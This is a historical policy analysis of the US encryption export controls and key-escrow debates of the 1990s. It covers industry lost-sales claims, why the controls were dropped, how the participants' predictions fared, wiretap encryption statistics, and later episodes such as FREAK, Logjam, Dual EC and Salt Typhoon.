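Abelson and colleagues' argument against stored keys does not require distrust of the government, since burglars and corrupt employees would threaten even a system run by honest officials. But their claim that every key-recovery system needs a sensitive secret that someone must guard for a long time is too broad. Denning's design, in which the telephone company helped to set up each call's key, did not need one, though it could not help with files and so escapes only part of the criticism. Abelson and colleagues also did not try to show that the added risk was greater than the benefit to the police. Someone could accept their whole argument and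 still support export controls, because the argument is about stored keys.

### Lost sales

Walker's company had an email encryption program that the British government might have bought. Export rules limited the program to 40-bit keys, and the British, who could already buy DES at home, declined. The company then paid British scientists to write the program again in Britain. Walker estimated the lost American sales at about 10,000 systems, or $2.5 million over several years.

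The larger fear was that customers who went abroad for encryption would buy other things there too. A subcommittee advising the president, which Hoffman and colleagues also quote, gave the example of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, and encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue.

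Estimating a national total from such cases took a lot of guesswork. The S.F. Examiner's *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996) reported a forecast that American companies would lose up to 30 percent of $200 billion in computer sales in 2000. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, had sponsored the forecast.

The best-known estimate came in April 1998 from Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton of the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank. They predicted losses of $35 billion to $95 billion from 1998 to 2002. According to Stanford University's *Current Risks*, they counted lost sales of encryption software, lost online commerce from customers who did not trust it, the resulting lost sales of network equipment, and "spillover" effects on other business. They also counted the cost to companies that would keep paying for expensive private networks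 because they thought the internet unsafe (Gillogly 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). Olbeter called it the first systematic estimate from outside the high-tech industry. Neither Gillogly nor McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, says who paid for the study, so it is unclear how independent of the industry it was.

There are good reasons to distrust the total. The top of the range is nearly three times the bottom, and much of it depends on how customers would have behaved under rules that did not exist. The news item that McCullagh passed on gave a total of $140 billion if the government also required key escrow, which implies about $44 billion for escrow alone. But the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that escrow would cost $200 million to $2 billion a year, or at most $10 billion over five years. Lost sales are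 also a poor measure of harm to a country, because workers and money that one industry cannot use may go to another. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the true loss is usually only a fraction of the lost sales. Walker's and Brokat's experiences show that American companies lost business because of the controls, but not whether the national loss was closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

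### The National Research Council's middle position

The National Research Council, Congress's main source of independent scientific advice, took a position between the two sides. Its committee, chaired by former deputy secretary of state Kenneth Dam, included lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence backgrounds. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996), the committee concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that "its advantages, on balance, outweigh the disadvantages". It opposed any law against making, selling or using encryption within the United States. But it wanted the government to keep some export controls and relax them only gradually, starting by letting companies export DES.

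This makes sense if controls can affect how fast encryption spreads but cannot stop it. The police and the NSA would have time to adapt, and businesses would get better protection in the meantime. But a limit that is reasonable one year may be useless the next. Zimmermann told the Senate in 1996 that permission to export DES would come "a day late and a dollar short". A Canadian engineer, Michael Wiener, had designed a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. A $100 million version would take two minutes.

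### The opponents' predictions

The list includes the National Research Council's forecast, although its committee did not oppose all controls.

1. 1988, May: criminals would use encryption actively and trade in anonymous markets, and this would not stop it from spreading.
2. June 1993, the Software Publishers Association: foreign companies that could not buy encryption from American firms would buy it elsewhere and stop being American customers.
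3. October 1993, Walker: unless the government relaxed its controls, the country's new information networks would very likely get their security from foreign suppliers.
4. October 1993, Walker: letting companies export DES would harm intelligence gathering no more than the worldwide spread of encryption already had.
5. January 1996, the thirteen technology companies' study: export controls would cost American firms up to $60 billion in computer sales in 2000.
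6. 1996, the National Research Council: widespread commercial and private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, in the United States and abroad.
7. June 1996, Zimmermann: computers, digital phones and similar devices would all use encryption, whatever the government did.
8. June 1996, Zimmermann: without strong encryption, new technology would give the government powers of automatic surveillance that Stalin could not have dreamed of.
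9. May 1997, Abelson and colleagues: if the government left the market alone, many applications would come with strong encryption that users hardly noticed.
10. May 1997, Abelson and colleagues: a global key-recovery system would inevitably release wrong keys and compromise security from time to time.
11. April 1998, Olbeter and Hamilton: the government's encryption policy would cost the United States $35 billion to $95 billion from 1998 to 2002.

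## Why the controls were abandoned

The US government gave up its limits on encryption in stages between 1996 and 2000. Most of the participants who have spoken about it since attribute this to fear that American companies would lose foreign customers. Another popular explanation is that the government had no choice, because programs like PGP had already put strong encryption on the internet and nobody could recall it. Governments should expect the same trouble with downloadable AI models if that explanation is right, but if the participants are right, whether limits on those models last depends much more on who stands to lose money.

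### From 40 bits to no limit

The table shows the strongest encryption that companies could generally export in ordinary software without giving the police a way in.

| Rules in force from | Key length | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | 40 bits | Government review |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | A commitment to build key recovery into later products |
| December 1998 | 56 bits, or more for uses such as banking and health | No commitment to key recovery |
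| January 2000 | Any length | Government review |

The Clinton Administration's *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (July 1996) proposed a voluntary system in which private companies would hold users' spare keys. Officials explained that short keys were not enough for the police because one wiretap can collect thousands of messages, which agents may need to read almost immediately. A machine that takes up to 18 minutes to find a 40-bit key could need nearly two weeks to decrypt a thousand messages, each with its own key.

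Companies had little reason to build key recovery into their products unless they got something in return. The CIA director, John Deutch, set out a bargain that September in memos to President Clinton and Vice President Gore, which the agency released in 2000. In *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, Deutch (2000) called export controls the government's "principal lever" because companies wanted products they could sell worldwide. He proposed letting companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to key recovery. He had rejected compulsion because he did not believe legislatures in the United States or abroad would ban unapproved encryption. He had also rejected doing nothing, partly because Congress might then lift the controls itself.

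The Justice Department objected that the government could not make companies keep their promises. It wanted a law that, after two years, would ban imports and perhaps domestic sales of encryption without key recovery. The White House science office worried instead that the government would find it hard to withdraw the permission once companies had it.

Gore announced the offer on October 1 in the *Statement of the Vice President* (1996). Licenses would last six months, and companies could renew them only by showing progress on key recovery. Leahy (1996), a Democratic senator, complained that this would push companies into key recovery "whether their customers want it or not".

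Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Jim Bidzos's firm RSA, formed a "key-recovery alliance" that month, which grew to more than fifty members. Jarvis and Martin could not establish how many intended to deliver key recovery. Bidzos recalled that some wanted to help and others just didn't want to say no to the government. Yet in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives".

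In November 1996 Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Companies had wanted the move because they found the Commerce Department faster and more predictable. But the move did not entitle them to export products just because foreigners could already buy similar ones elsewhere. Under the draft order attached to Deutch's memo, officials could refuse a license even then, and the Justice Department could review every application.

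### The failure to win foreign support

Key recovery also depended on cooperation from other governments. If only American products came with recoverable keys, a foreign bank could buy from a supplier in another country. The administration therefore sought an endorsement from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. France supported the idea, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds.

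OECD members agreed on the *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* in March 1997. The guidelines permit governments to allow lawful access to keys or decrypted messages, but neither recommend nor oppose laws to provide it. The United States had asked for support for its proposal and did not get it. Marc Rotenberg of EPIC described this as an explicit rejection of the American proposal, though "rejection" is too strong for a neutral text.

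American officials remained optimistic in public. In September 1997, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Robert Litt told a House subcommittee that much of the world was reaching a consensus in favor of key recovery (Litt 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*). Within weeks, the European Commission published a paper that made his claim hard to believe.

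The Commission cited the cryptographers' study of May 1997 on the risks of stored keys, and added that criminals could easily get around the system. Someone could encrypt a message with their own secret key, then encrypt the result with an approved product. The police would discover the inner layer only when they tried to read the message. The Commission also noted that people could download encryption software, so a ban might leave honest users unprotected without stopping criminals. It doubted that people would shop or bank online if they thought the authorities might be watching.

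The Commission left open the possibility of regulation. It accepted that controls could make it harder for criminals to use encryption, and said that any rules should go no further than necessary. Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, told the UK Parliament in December 1997 that the paper was a consultation document, mainly about digital signatures. Even so, the administration now had little prospect of a worldwide key-recovery system.

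### The reversal

The outcome in Washington was less certain. In September 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh raised the possibility of requiring key recovery in all encryption products made in or imported into the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill would instead have prevented compulsory key escrow and removed most export limits. Kehl and colleagues report that the bill eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the 435 House members but fewer than the 290 needed there to override a presidential veto if every member voted. It never became law.

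In September 1998, as the two-year permission to export 56-bit products neared its end, Gore let companies keep exporting them and dropped the demand for key-recovery plans. As the White House science office had predicted, the permission was hard to take back. Gore also allowed exports of stronger encryption for financial, medical and some other commercial uses.

The following August, an advisory subcommittee recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits. The administration went further on September 16, 1999, in *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (White House, 1999). *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno et al., 1999) set out the strategy behind the change. Reno was the attorney general, so the Justice Department had now endorsed a policy it had resisted. The *New York Times* reported that the White House had overridden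 pressure from her department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

To partly make up for the police's loss of the controls, Clinton asked Congress to fund an FBI technical center that would help police forces around the country deal with encryption (Clinton 1999, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The administration wanted $80 million for the center, according to the ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules*. The administration had dropped a more aggressive plan to let agents more easily enter suspects' homes secretly and disable the security on their computers.

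Companies and campaigners called the Commerce Department's first draft of the new rules too restrictive. Widescreen Review, a trade publication, reported that officials delayed the final version until mid-January 2000 to consider the complaints. That version let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad. It also exempted published source code, the human-readable form of a program, ending the legal uncertainty around releases like PGP.

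Some controls remained. Companies still had to submit many products for review, and people who published encryption source code had to notify the government. Officials also kept restrictions on sales to foreign governments and militaries and on exports to sanctioned countries. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

### What the participants remember

Jarvis and Martin tried to find out why the government dropped key escrow, a change they date to about late 1997. They asked 55 people for interviews, and eleven agreed. Jarvis spoke to them by video between January and March 2021 and asked each of them the same questions. Besides Baker, Denning, Bidzos and McConnell, the interviewees included another former NSA official, a former Commerce Department official, a software lobbyist and several privacy advocates.

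Most of them thought the threat to foreign sales had made key escrow politically impossible. McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". He said privacy groups also made their case, but officials were more receptive to the business argument. Denning also thought industry had played perhaps the largest role, and added that the FBI had not had much trouble with encryption. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, would not pick out one main cause, but he said everyone understood that key escrow could not work if companies refused to build it.

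Baker said that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim that key escrow would ruin foreign sales. He suggested that companies could have stored Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under the control of Turkish courts. But nobody in industry wanted to try this, and officials had no credible market research. The companies could therefore defeat the policy with their claim about foreign sales, even if it was exaggerated.

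The interviewees gave much less weight to the other explanations:

- **PGP.** Denning said it had "no impact at all" on the policy, and McConnell called it "background noise". Several people remembered it as too difficult for ordinary users.
- **Blaze's discovery.** Nobody named it as the decisive reason. Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip, but the government went on promoting other forms of key escrow for three more years.
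- **The courts.** Opinion was divided over lawsuits that treated encryption code as protected speech. McConnell said the cases never came up in the policy papers his group sent to senior officials, whereas Rotenberg thought they were influential.
- **Congress.** Nobody treated the deadlock there as a major cause.

Richard George, a former technical director in the part of the NSA that protected American communications, dissented most clearly. He called the court rulings the "main driver" and thought the administration had also recognized how many Americans objected on privacy grounds. He did not see industry as a big influence, though Jarvis and Martin question whether he was in a position to see the companies' lobbying.

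Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier cannot settle why the controls were abandoned. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy rules may have limited what former officials could say, and that witnesses may have wanted to protect their reputations. Bidzos, for example, credited the lobbying networks he had used himself. The sample also included no FBI official and no member of Congress, so it is weak evidence of how much Congress mattered.

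Deutch's memos are a useful check because he wrote them while officials were still deciding. He listed the risk of a bill from Congress among his reasons for acting, so lawmakers could influence the policy without passing anything. McConnell himself remembered industry as very effective at winning support in Congress. The two explanations therefore overlap, since much of the pressure from Congress came from industry.

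The interviews also leave the 1999 decision on exports largely unexplained, because Jarvis asked about key escrow. Many of the same pressures applied, though. The trade group CCIA announced an undated letter to the White House opposing the encryption policy, signed by the US Chamber of Commerce, the main manufacturers' association and a leading digital rights group. Baker said that Silicon Valley and privacy campaigners usually win when they work together, and that campaigners are much weaker alone. Such an alliance is probably the best explanation of the 1999 decision too, but the evidence is circumstantial.

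### How much published code mattered

The dates do not fit very well with the popular account that the controls were abandoned because strong encryption was already available abroad. PGP spread abroad in 1991, and Stephen Walker was buying DES programs from foreign companies by 1993, yet the government kept its limits on mass-market products until 2000. Published code had made it impossible to keep strong encryption from determined users, but officials had never expected to do that.

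The availability of encryption abroad still mattered, because the companies' case depended on customers being able to switch to foreign suppliers. Those suppliers could build good products because researchers had published the methods. By late 1997, McConnell said, the general feeling in government was that the horses were out of the barn, so there was no point in holding back American industry. Reinsch also remembered that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, officials preferred them to buy an American product, which the government would know something about, over an Israeli or Russian one.

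Published knowledge helped to end the controls mainly by making them expensive. It might have had little effect without companies that had foreign sales to lose and the means to lobby. The European Commission is a partial exception, since it cited the easy availability of free software as a direct argument against restrictions.

### Whether the controls bought time

The controls were meant to keep strong encryption out of the products that most people used, and for part of the 1990s they did. Netscape, for example, made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for foreigners. The 128-bit version was harder to get, so many Americans ended up with the weaker one. Late in the decade, Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Congress that criminals and hostile governments could already get the strongest encryption,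 while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products. He meant this as a criticism of the controls, but it is also evidence that they were slowing ordinary use.

It is harder to say how long the delay lasted. Encryption did not become routine soon after January 2000, as would be expected if the controls had been the main obstacle. Online shops and banks relied on it, but most other services took much longer. Google began encrypting all Gmail connections by default in 2010. Apple and Google announced default encryption for the contents of new phones in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance had made customers more suspicious. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable even to the company, in 2016. According to Mozilla's measurements, the share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections reached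 half only in early 2017. Those measurements do not go back as far as 2010, so they cannot show the whole trend, but they do show how much of the web was still unencrypted long after the controls ended.

Other obstacles must explain most of those later years of delay. Encryption cost website owners money and took computing power, and few customers asked for it. Hardly any Americans had used PGP earlier either, even though the controls did not stop them.

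The controls therefore directly delayed the spread of strong encryption by perhaps five years, from the arrival of encrypted browsing in the mid-1990s to January 2000. That is probably an overestimate, because some users would have been slow to adopt strong encryption anyway. But the effect could have lasted longer if the controls discouraged companies from designing products around strong encryption, and weak export versions certainly remained in software for many years.

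The value of a delay also depends on how the government uses it. The FBI's technical center was a modest start, and the NSA did much more in secret. Jarvis and Martin cite a 2010 British intelligence document that describes a decade-long NSA effort to break widely used internet encryption, which would have begun around 2000. They suggest that the agency may have turned to covert methods because it had lost the public argument. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not prove it.

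Baker still believes the NSA was right to worry. He told Jarvis in 2021 that the world was only beginning to feel the effects of unbreakable encryption in mass-market products, more than twenty years after the government stopped trying to prevent it.

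## Which predictions came true

Together, the two sides made twenty testable forecasts. Several depended on a condition that never arose, so the table lists them as untested. For example, Abelson and colleagues described what would go wrong with a global key-recovery system, but nobody built one.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 1992 | Unregulated encryption would give criminals a sanctuary from legal process | Partly true, from about 2016 |
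| FBI, NSA and Justice Department, 1993 | Encryption would soon be common in every kind of communication | True, but about twenty years late |
| FBI, NSA and Justice Department, 1993 | Police access would work only if a law put it in every product | Probably true; the voluntary scheme failed and Congress never required one |
| Denning, 1993 | Most criminals would buy encryption and not write their own | True |
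| Denning, 1993 | Other governments would want products with lawful access, and American companies could lead in selling them | Half true; governments wanted access, but no such market appeared |
| FBI, 1993 | Losing electronic surveillance would reverse thirty years of success against organized crime | Untested; the police never lost it |
| White House, 1993 | Key escrow would give Americans safer, easier and cheaper encryption | False |
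| Freeh, 1995 | Unless the country acted soon, criminals would use telephones with impunity | False for over a decade, then partly true |
| Freeh, after July 1996 | Encryption without key recovery would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism | False so far |
| May, 1988 | Criminals would use encryption and anonymous markets, and this would not stop it spreading | True |
| Software Publishers Association, 1993 | Foreign customers would buy encryption elsewhere and leave American firms | True of some customers |
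| Walker, 1993 | Without looser controls, new networks would very likely get their security from foreign suppliers | Mostly false |
| Walker, 1993 | Exporting DES would do no extra harm to intelligence gathering | Unknown; the evidence is secret |
| Thirteen technology companies, 1996 | Controls would cost up to $60 billion in sales in 2000 | Untested; most controls ended that January |
| National Research Council, 1996 | Widespread use of encryption was inevitable | It did become widespread |
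| Zimmermann, 1996 | Computers and digital phones would all use encryption, whatever the government did | Nearly all do, but the government had stopped resisting |
| Zimmermann, 1996 | Without strong encryption, governments would gain vast powers of automatic surveillance | Untested, though such powers grew even with encryption |
| Abelson and colleagues, 1997 | The market would build in strong encryption that users hardly noticed | True, but slowly |
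| Abelson and colleagues, 1997 | A global key-recovery system would sometimes release wrong keys and compromise security | Untested |
| Olbeter and Hamilton, 1998 | Encryption policy would cost $35 billion to $95 billion by 2002 | Untested; most controls ended midway |

Both sides expected encryption to become common, and both expected it too soon. They disagreed mainly about what would follow.

Clipper came in a $1,000 device when PGP was free. The anonymous markets that May predicted arrived in 2011 with Silk Road, a website that sold illegal drugs for bitcoin, though the FBI closed it in 2013 and arrested its founder. In 1998, a digital rights group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA may therefore have lost little from exports of DES, though only the agency knows whether it did.

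### Wiretaps

Freeh's warning about telephones is the easiest to check, because American courts publish an annual count of criminal wiretaps. Prosecutors report whether agents encountered encryption on each wiretap and whether they could read the messages anyway. The count excludes foreign intelligence wiretaps.

*Going Dark*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, added up the wiretap reports for 2001 to 2014. Agents encountered encryption in 147 of 32,539 wiretaps and failed to read it in 15. All 15 failures came in 2012 or later, at least twenty years after the FBI's classified warning. In the table below, the 2015 figures come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption*, and those for later years come from the federal judiciary's own reports, published by U.S. Courts.

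| Year | Wiretaps | Met encryption | Unreadable | Unreadable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 147 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2017 | 3,813 | 159 | 134 | 3.5% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 13.6% |
| 2021 | 2,245 | 359 | 332 | 14.8% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23.2% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28.0% |

In July 2015, *Deputy Attorney General Sally Quillian Yates and FBI Director James B. Comey* told the Senate that new technology had "eroded our ability" to obtain evidence with a court order. Encryption defeated 11 wiretaps that year and 101 the next, according to Code and Dagger's *5 Things You (Probably) Didn't Know About Wiretaps*. WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption in April 2016, and the timing suggests that popular apps caused the increase.

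The percentages for recent years are probably too low because they count wiretaps with no prosecutor's report as if agents had met no encryption. In 2025 agents met encryption in 30% of all 1,735 authorized wiretaps, but U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 329 for which no prosecutor's report had arrived. Among the other 1,406, 37% met encryption and 35% were unreadable. The same correction gives 31% unreadable for 2024 and 21% for 2019. It assumes that the missing wiretaps resemble the others, which may be wrong, since some prosecutors hold back reports to protect a continuing investigation.

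The number of unreadable wiretaps fell from 533 in 2024 to 486 in 2025. Their share rose only because the total number of wiretaps fell faster. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps dropped from 1,157 to 416 after it had cleared a backlog of cases, which has nothing to do with encryption.

Even a complete count of failed wiretaps could understate the problem, because it would leave out wiretaps that agents never requested. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said that if agents expect a target to use encryption, "they're not going to pursue it". The total number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, as one would expect if agents were giving up on them, but changes in drug enforcement could also explain much of the drop. Hess had no figures of her own and admitted, The Intercept reported, that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data".

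The count can also overstate the harm. A wiretap counts as "unreadable" if agents met any encryption they could not break, even if they could still hear the suspect's ordinary calls. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of that year. Prosecutors also do not all fill in the forms the same way. A Federal Judicial Center study quoted by the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder warned that every county prosecutor might have "a unique interpretation of what must be reported".

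Freeh was therefore wrong about the 1990s and the decade after, and partly right about the years since 2016. His larger claim was that encryption would devastate the fight against crime, and there is no sign that it did. By the FBI's count, the rate of violent crime in the United States fell by about half between 1993 and 2022. Many things affect crime, and the rate might have fallen further if wiretaps had been easier.

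### The count of locked phones

Police also want to read what is stored on phones they have seized. The FBI said it had been unable to open 7,775 devices in fiscal year 2017, which Director Christopher Wray called "a major public safety issue". In May 2018 the bureau admitted that the number was wrong. *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* (Meyer, 2018) put the real figure at between 1,000 and 2,000.

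The bureau blamed programming errors. It had drawn on three databases and counted some phones more than once. Stanford CIS (2018), an internet law center, relayed a report that a contractor had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices. An internal estimate was about 1,200 devices, and the public figure was more than six times that estimate.

The count of uncracked devices had risen suspiciously fast. It was 880 for 2016, but officials' running totals for 2017 had passed 3,000 after six months and 6,000 after ten. The FBI later attached corrections to speeches that used these totals, according to Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers* (2018).

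Even 1,200 locked phones could conceal evidence of serious crimes, but investigators may later find a way to open some of them. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help open an iPhone that belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside firm found a way in. A 2018 survey of police agencies, described by the startup lobby group Engine, did not find encryption among their biggest problems in getting digital evidence.

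### The "golden age of surveillance"

Critics of the FBI argue that the police have gained far more from digital technology than they have lost to encryption. Peter Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's review of the intelligence agencies, calls the present a "golden age of surveillance". *Testimony by Peter Swire* (2015) lists three gains for investigators: records of where people have been, records of whom they contact, and databases about many other parts of their lives. Mobile phones provide much of this automatically, because a phone company has to know where a phone is to deliver a call, even if the call is encrypted.

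Swire's best example was the text message. In the early 1990s people sent very few, and by 2010 they sent more than six trillion a year. Investigators could get the content of most texts from the provider, and for the rest they could often learn who had written to whom. Much of what the police have "lost" to encrypted messaging is therefore conversation that would once have taken place in person and left no record.

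The argument is strong as a comparison of totals but weaker when applied to a particular case. Location records may put a suspect at a warehouse without showing what he agreed to do there. Swire also wrongly doubted that end-to-end encryption would become widespread, because people who lost their keys would lose their messages. Nine months later, WhatsApp had given it to about a billion people by having their phones manage the keys for them. He was more accurate about backups, since many users continued to store copies of their messages online in a form that companies could read and hand over.

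Zimmermann also warned about automatic surveillance. Strong encryption became legal and common, but governments still gained great powers to track people. Zimmermann had concentrated on the content of conversations, which encryption protects well. Encryption does much less to stop anyone from working out who a person is or where they have been.

### Phones made for criminals

Some criminals bought phones that could do little except send encrypted messages, and the police broke into several of the networks behind them. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators got into EncroChat, a service with about 60,000 users. They put software on the handsets that copied messages in readable form, without breaking the encryption. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests worldwide. That was more than all the American wiretaps of 2025 had produced by the end of that year.

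The FBI secretly ran its own encrypted phone network, ANOM. An informant sold the phones to criminals, who recommended them to one another. Each message carried a hidden key that let the police decrypt it, much as the Clipper chip's access field would have. By June 2021 the police had read about 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices, and they arrested more than 800 people. Criminals had avoided the Clipper chip because the government announced that it could decrypt the chip's traffic, but they paid for ANOM phones without knowing that the police could read their messages.

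These cases support Denning's prediction that criminals would buy encryption rather than write it. They also show that encryption did not give organized crime the refuge the FBI had feared. But the method depends on finding a service whose customers are mostly criminals. The police could not justify putting spyware on every WhatsApp user's phone to catch the few who deal cocaine, and a dealer who switches to WhatsApp is harder to single out.

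### Whether the NSA was right

In a 1994 *Wired* article defending Clipper, Stewart Baker predicted that if encryption became universal, "every criminal will gain a guaranteed refuge from the police without lifting a finger." Elon University has archived the remark. He was right that criminals would get encryption without effort, because phones and messaging apps now encrypt by default. He was wrong that it would guarantee them a refuge, since police managed to read the messages of customers of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service.

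His 2021 claim that the NSA had been right to worry has better support. The agency feared encryption in mass-market products much more than it feared PGP. Unreadable wiretaps followed the pattern its officials expected. They stayed extremely rare for two decades after PGP's release and became common only after large companies built strong encryption into widely used products.

Someone can accept Baker's forecast of what the authorities would lose and still think the controls should have been lifted because the public gained more. A different Baker, James, reached that conclusion after serving as the FBI's chief lawyer during its fight with Apple. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that by 2019 he preferred strong encryption to guaranteed police access (Schneier (2019), in *Former FBI General Counsel Jim Baker Chooses Encryption Over Backdoors*).

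### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

Opponents of the government's policy had warned that weakened encryption would endanger ordinary users. Two discoveries in 2015 showed that it could still endanger them fifteen years after the rules changed.

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, software makers included export-grade methods so that American websites could communicate with the browsers with weaker encryption sold abroad. Many websites still supported those methods in 2015, although hardly any browsers requested them.

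The first attack, FREAK, exploited export-grade RSA keys, which export rules had limited to 512 bits. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the secret key. The length of an RSA key isn't directly comparable to that of a 40-bit shared key, because finding the primes takes much less work than trying every possible key. By 2015 an attacker could find them in about seven hours on rented computers, for around $100.

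Suppose someone is using a bank's website over the wireless network in a café, and an attacker controls the network. The attack would run as follows:

1. The browser sends the bank a list of strong methods, and the attacker replaces it with a request for export-grade RSA.
2. The bank's server replies with a 512-bit public key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key, but a bug makes it accept one.
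4. The browser uses the weak key to send the secret from which both sides will make their shared key.
5. The attacker, who has already found the two primes, unscrambles that secret and can read or change everything that follows.

Many servers reused a 512-bit key until someone restarted them, so an attacker could spend the seven hours needed to find its primes in advance, instead of while a customer waited. When researchers announced the attack, more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's.

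The second attack, Logjam, worked on connections that created their keys with the same kind of arithmetic as Denning's telephone design, using a public prime p. The attacker again changed the browser's request, and the server replied with a 512-bit prime. This time the attack did not need a bug, because the browser could not detect from the server's reply that anyone had asked for an export-grade method.

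Breaking a connection required a long calculation, but most of it depended only on the prime number the server used. Reusing a prime had seemed harmless, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. The researchers spent a week on the calculation for that prime, after which they could break each connection that used it in about a minute. This exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites.

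Companies soon fixed both flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used either on a large scale, so the damage may have been small. Still, rules that the government meant to keep foreigners' encryption weak ended up endangering Americans using up-to-date browsers on American websites. None of the opponents' listed predictions had mentioned that danger.

### The Snowden disclosures

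In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. The documents described a program, costing about $250 million a year, to influence the design of commercial products and make their encryption easier to defeat. The Stringer quotes *The Guardian*'s report of "covert measures to ensure NSA control over setting of international encryption standards".

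Suspicion fell on Dual EC, a random number generator that the US standards agency had approved in 2006. Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose Dual EC's two published constants could have kept a secret relationship between them, and used it to predict the generator's later output from a small sample. The NSA had supplied the constants. The standards agency told people to stop using Dual EC after the disclosures, and later withdrew it.

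The American company Juniper used Dual EC, with its own constant, in equipment that protects office networks. In 2012 intruders changed the constant, which would have let them decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers. Juniper didn't find the change until 2015. This is good evidence for the cryptographers' claim that a way in for one party may become a way in for another, although Dual EC was a secret weakness, with none of the safeguards of a public escrow system.

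The disclosures also complicate the government's claim that it was losing access. In the years when officials said they were "going dark", the NSA had found other ways to read a great deal of encrypted traffic. The review group on which Swire served received top-secret briefings on these methods and unanimously recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine efforts to create encryption standards".

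### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers, whom investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies. Some of those companies ran systems for court-ordered wiretaps, as the 1994 wiretap law required. Critics of police access saw this as the disaster they had long predicted. The computer scientist Susan Landau, who co-wrote a critical study of wiretapping, made the connection at a congressional hearing, according to the blog net.wars.

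The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed part of this in November 2024. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered requests from the police. News outlets also reported that the hackers had been inside the wiretap systems. Officials have not shown publicly that the hackers entered the networks through those systems or used them to listen to calls. Much of the theft could have happened without any wiretap law, since phone companies keep call records for their own purposes.

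Even the confirmed part matters, because a foreign government could use a list of police requests to learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that systems for secret police access would attract attackers, and this one probably did. But it held no store of encryption keys, so their forecast about a global key-recovery system remains untested.

In a reversal, the government's cybersecurity agency responded in December 2024 by advising senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. An FBI official also recommended encryption to the public, though the bureau still wanted companies to be able to answer court orders.

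### Online commerce

Kehl and colleagues say that the campaigners of the 1990s "were proven right", and their first piece of evidence is the growth of the internet economy. The Census Bureau estimates that American online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $1.2 trillion in 2024. Banking, tax returns and medical records also moved online. None of these services would be safe if anyone on the network could read a customer's password.

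That makes encryption necessary for the growth, but it doesn't show that ending the export controls caused it. Kehl and colleagues name Amazon (1994), eBay (1995) and PayPal (1998) as companies founded in the five years after the defeat of the Clipper chip, but all three began while the controls were still in force. American customers could legally use 128-bit encryption throughout that time. The spread of fast connections and smartphones would have increased online shopping under almost any export rules, and American law already limited how much a customer could lose if a credit card was stolen.

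A better test would compare countries. France, for example, restricted encryption at home until 1999. If French online shopping had lagged behind that of similar countries and then caught up, the case for decontrol would be stronger. Kehl and colleagues make no such comparison.

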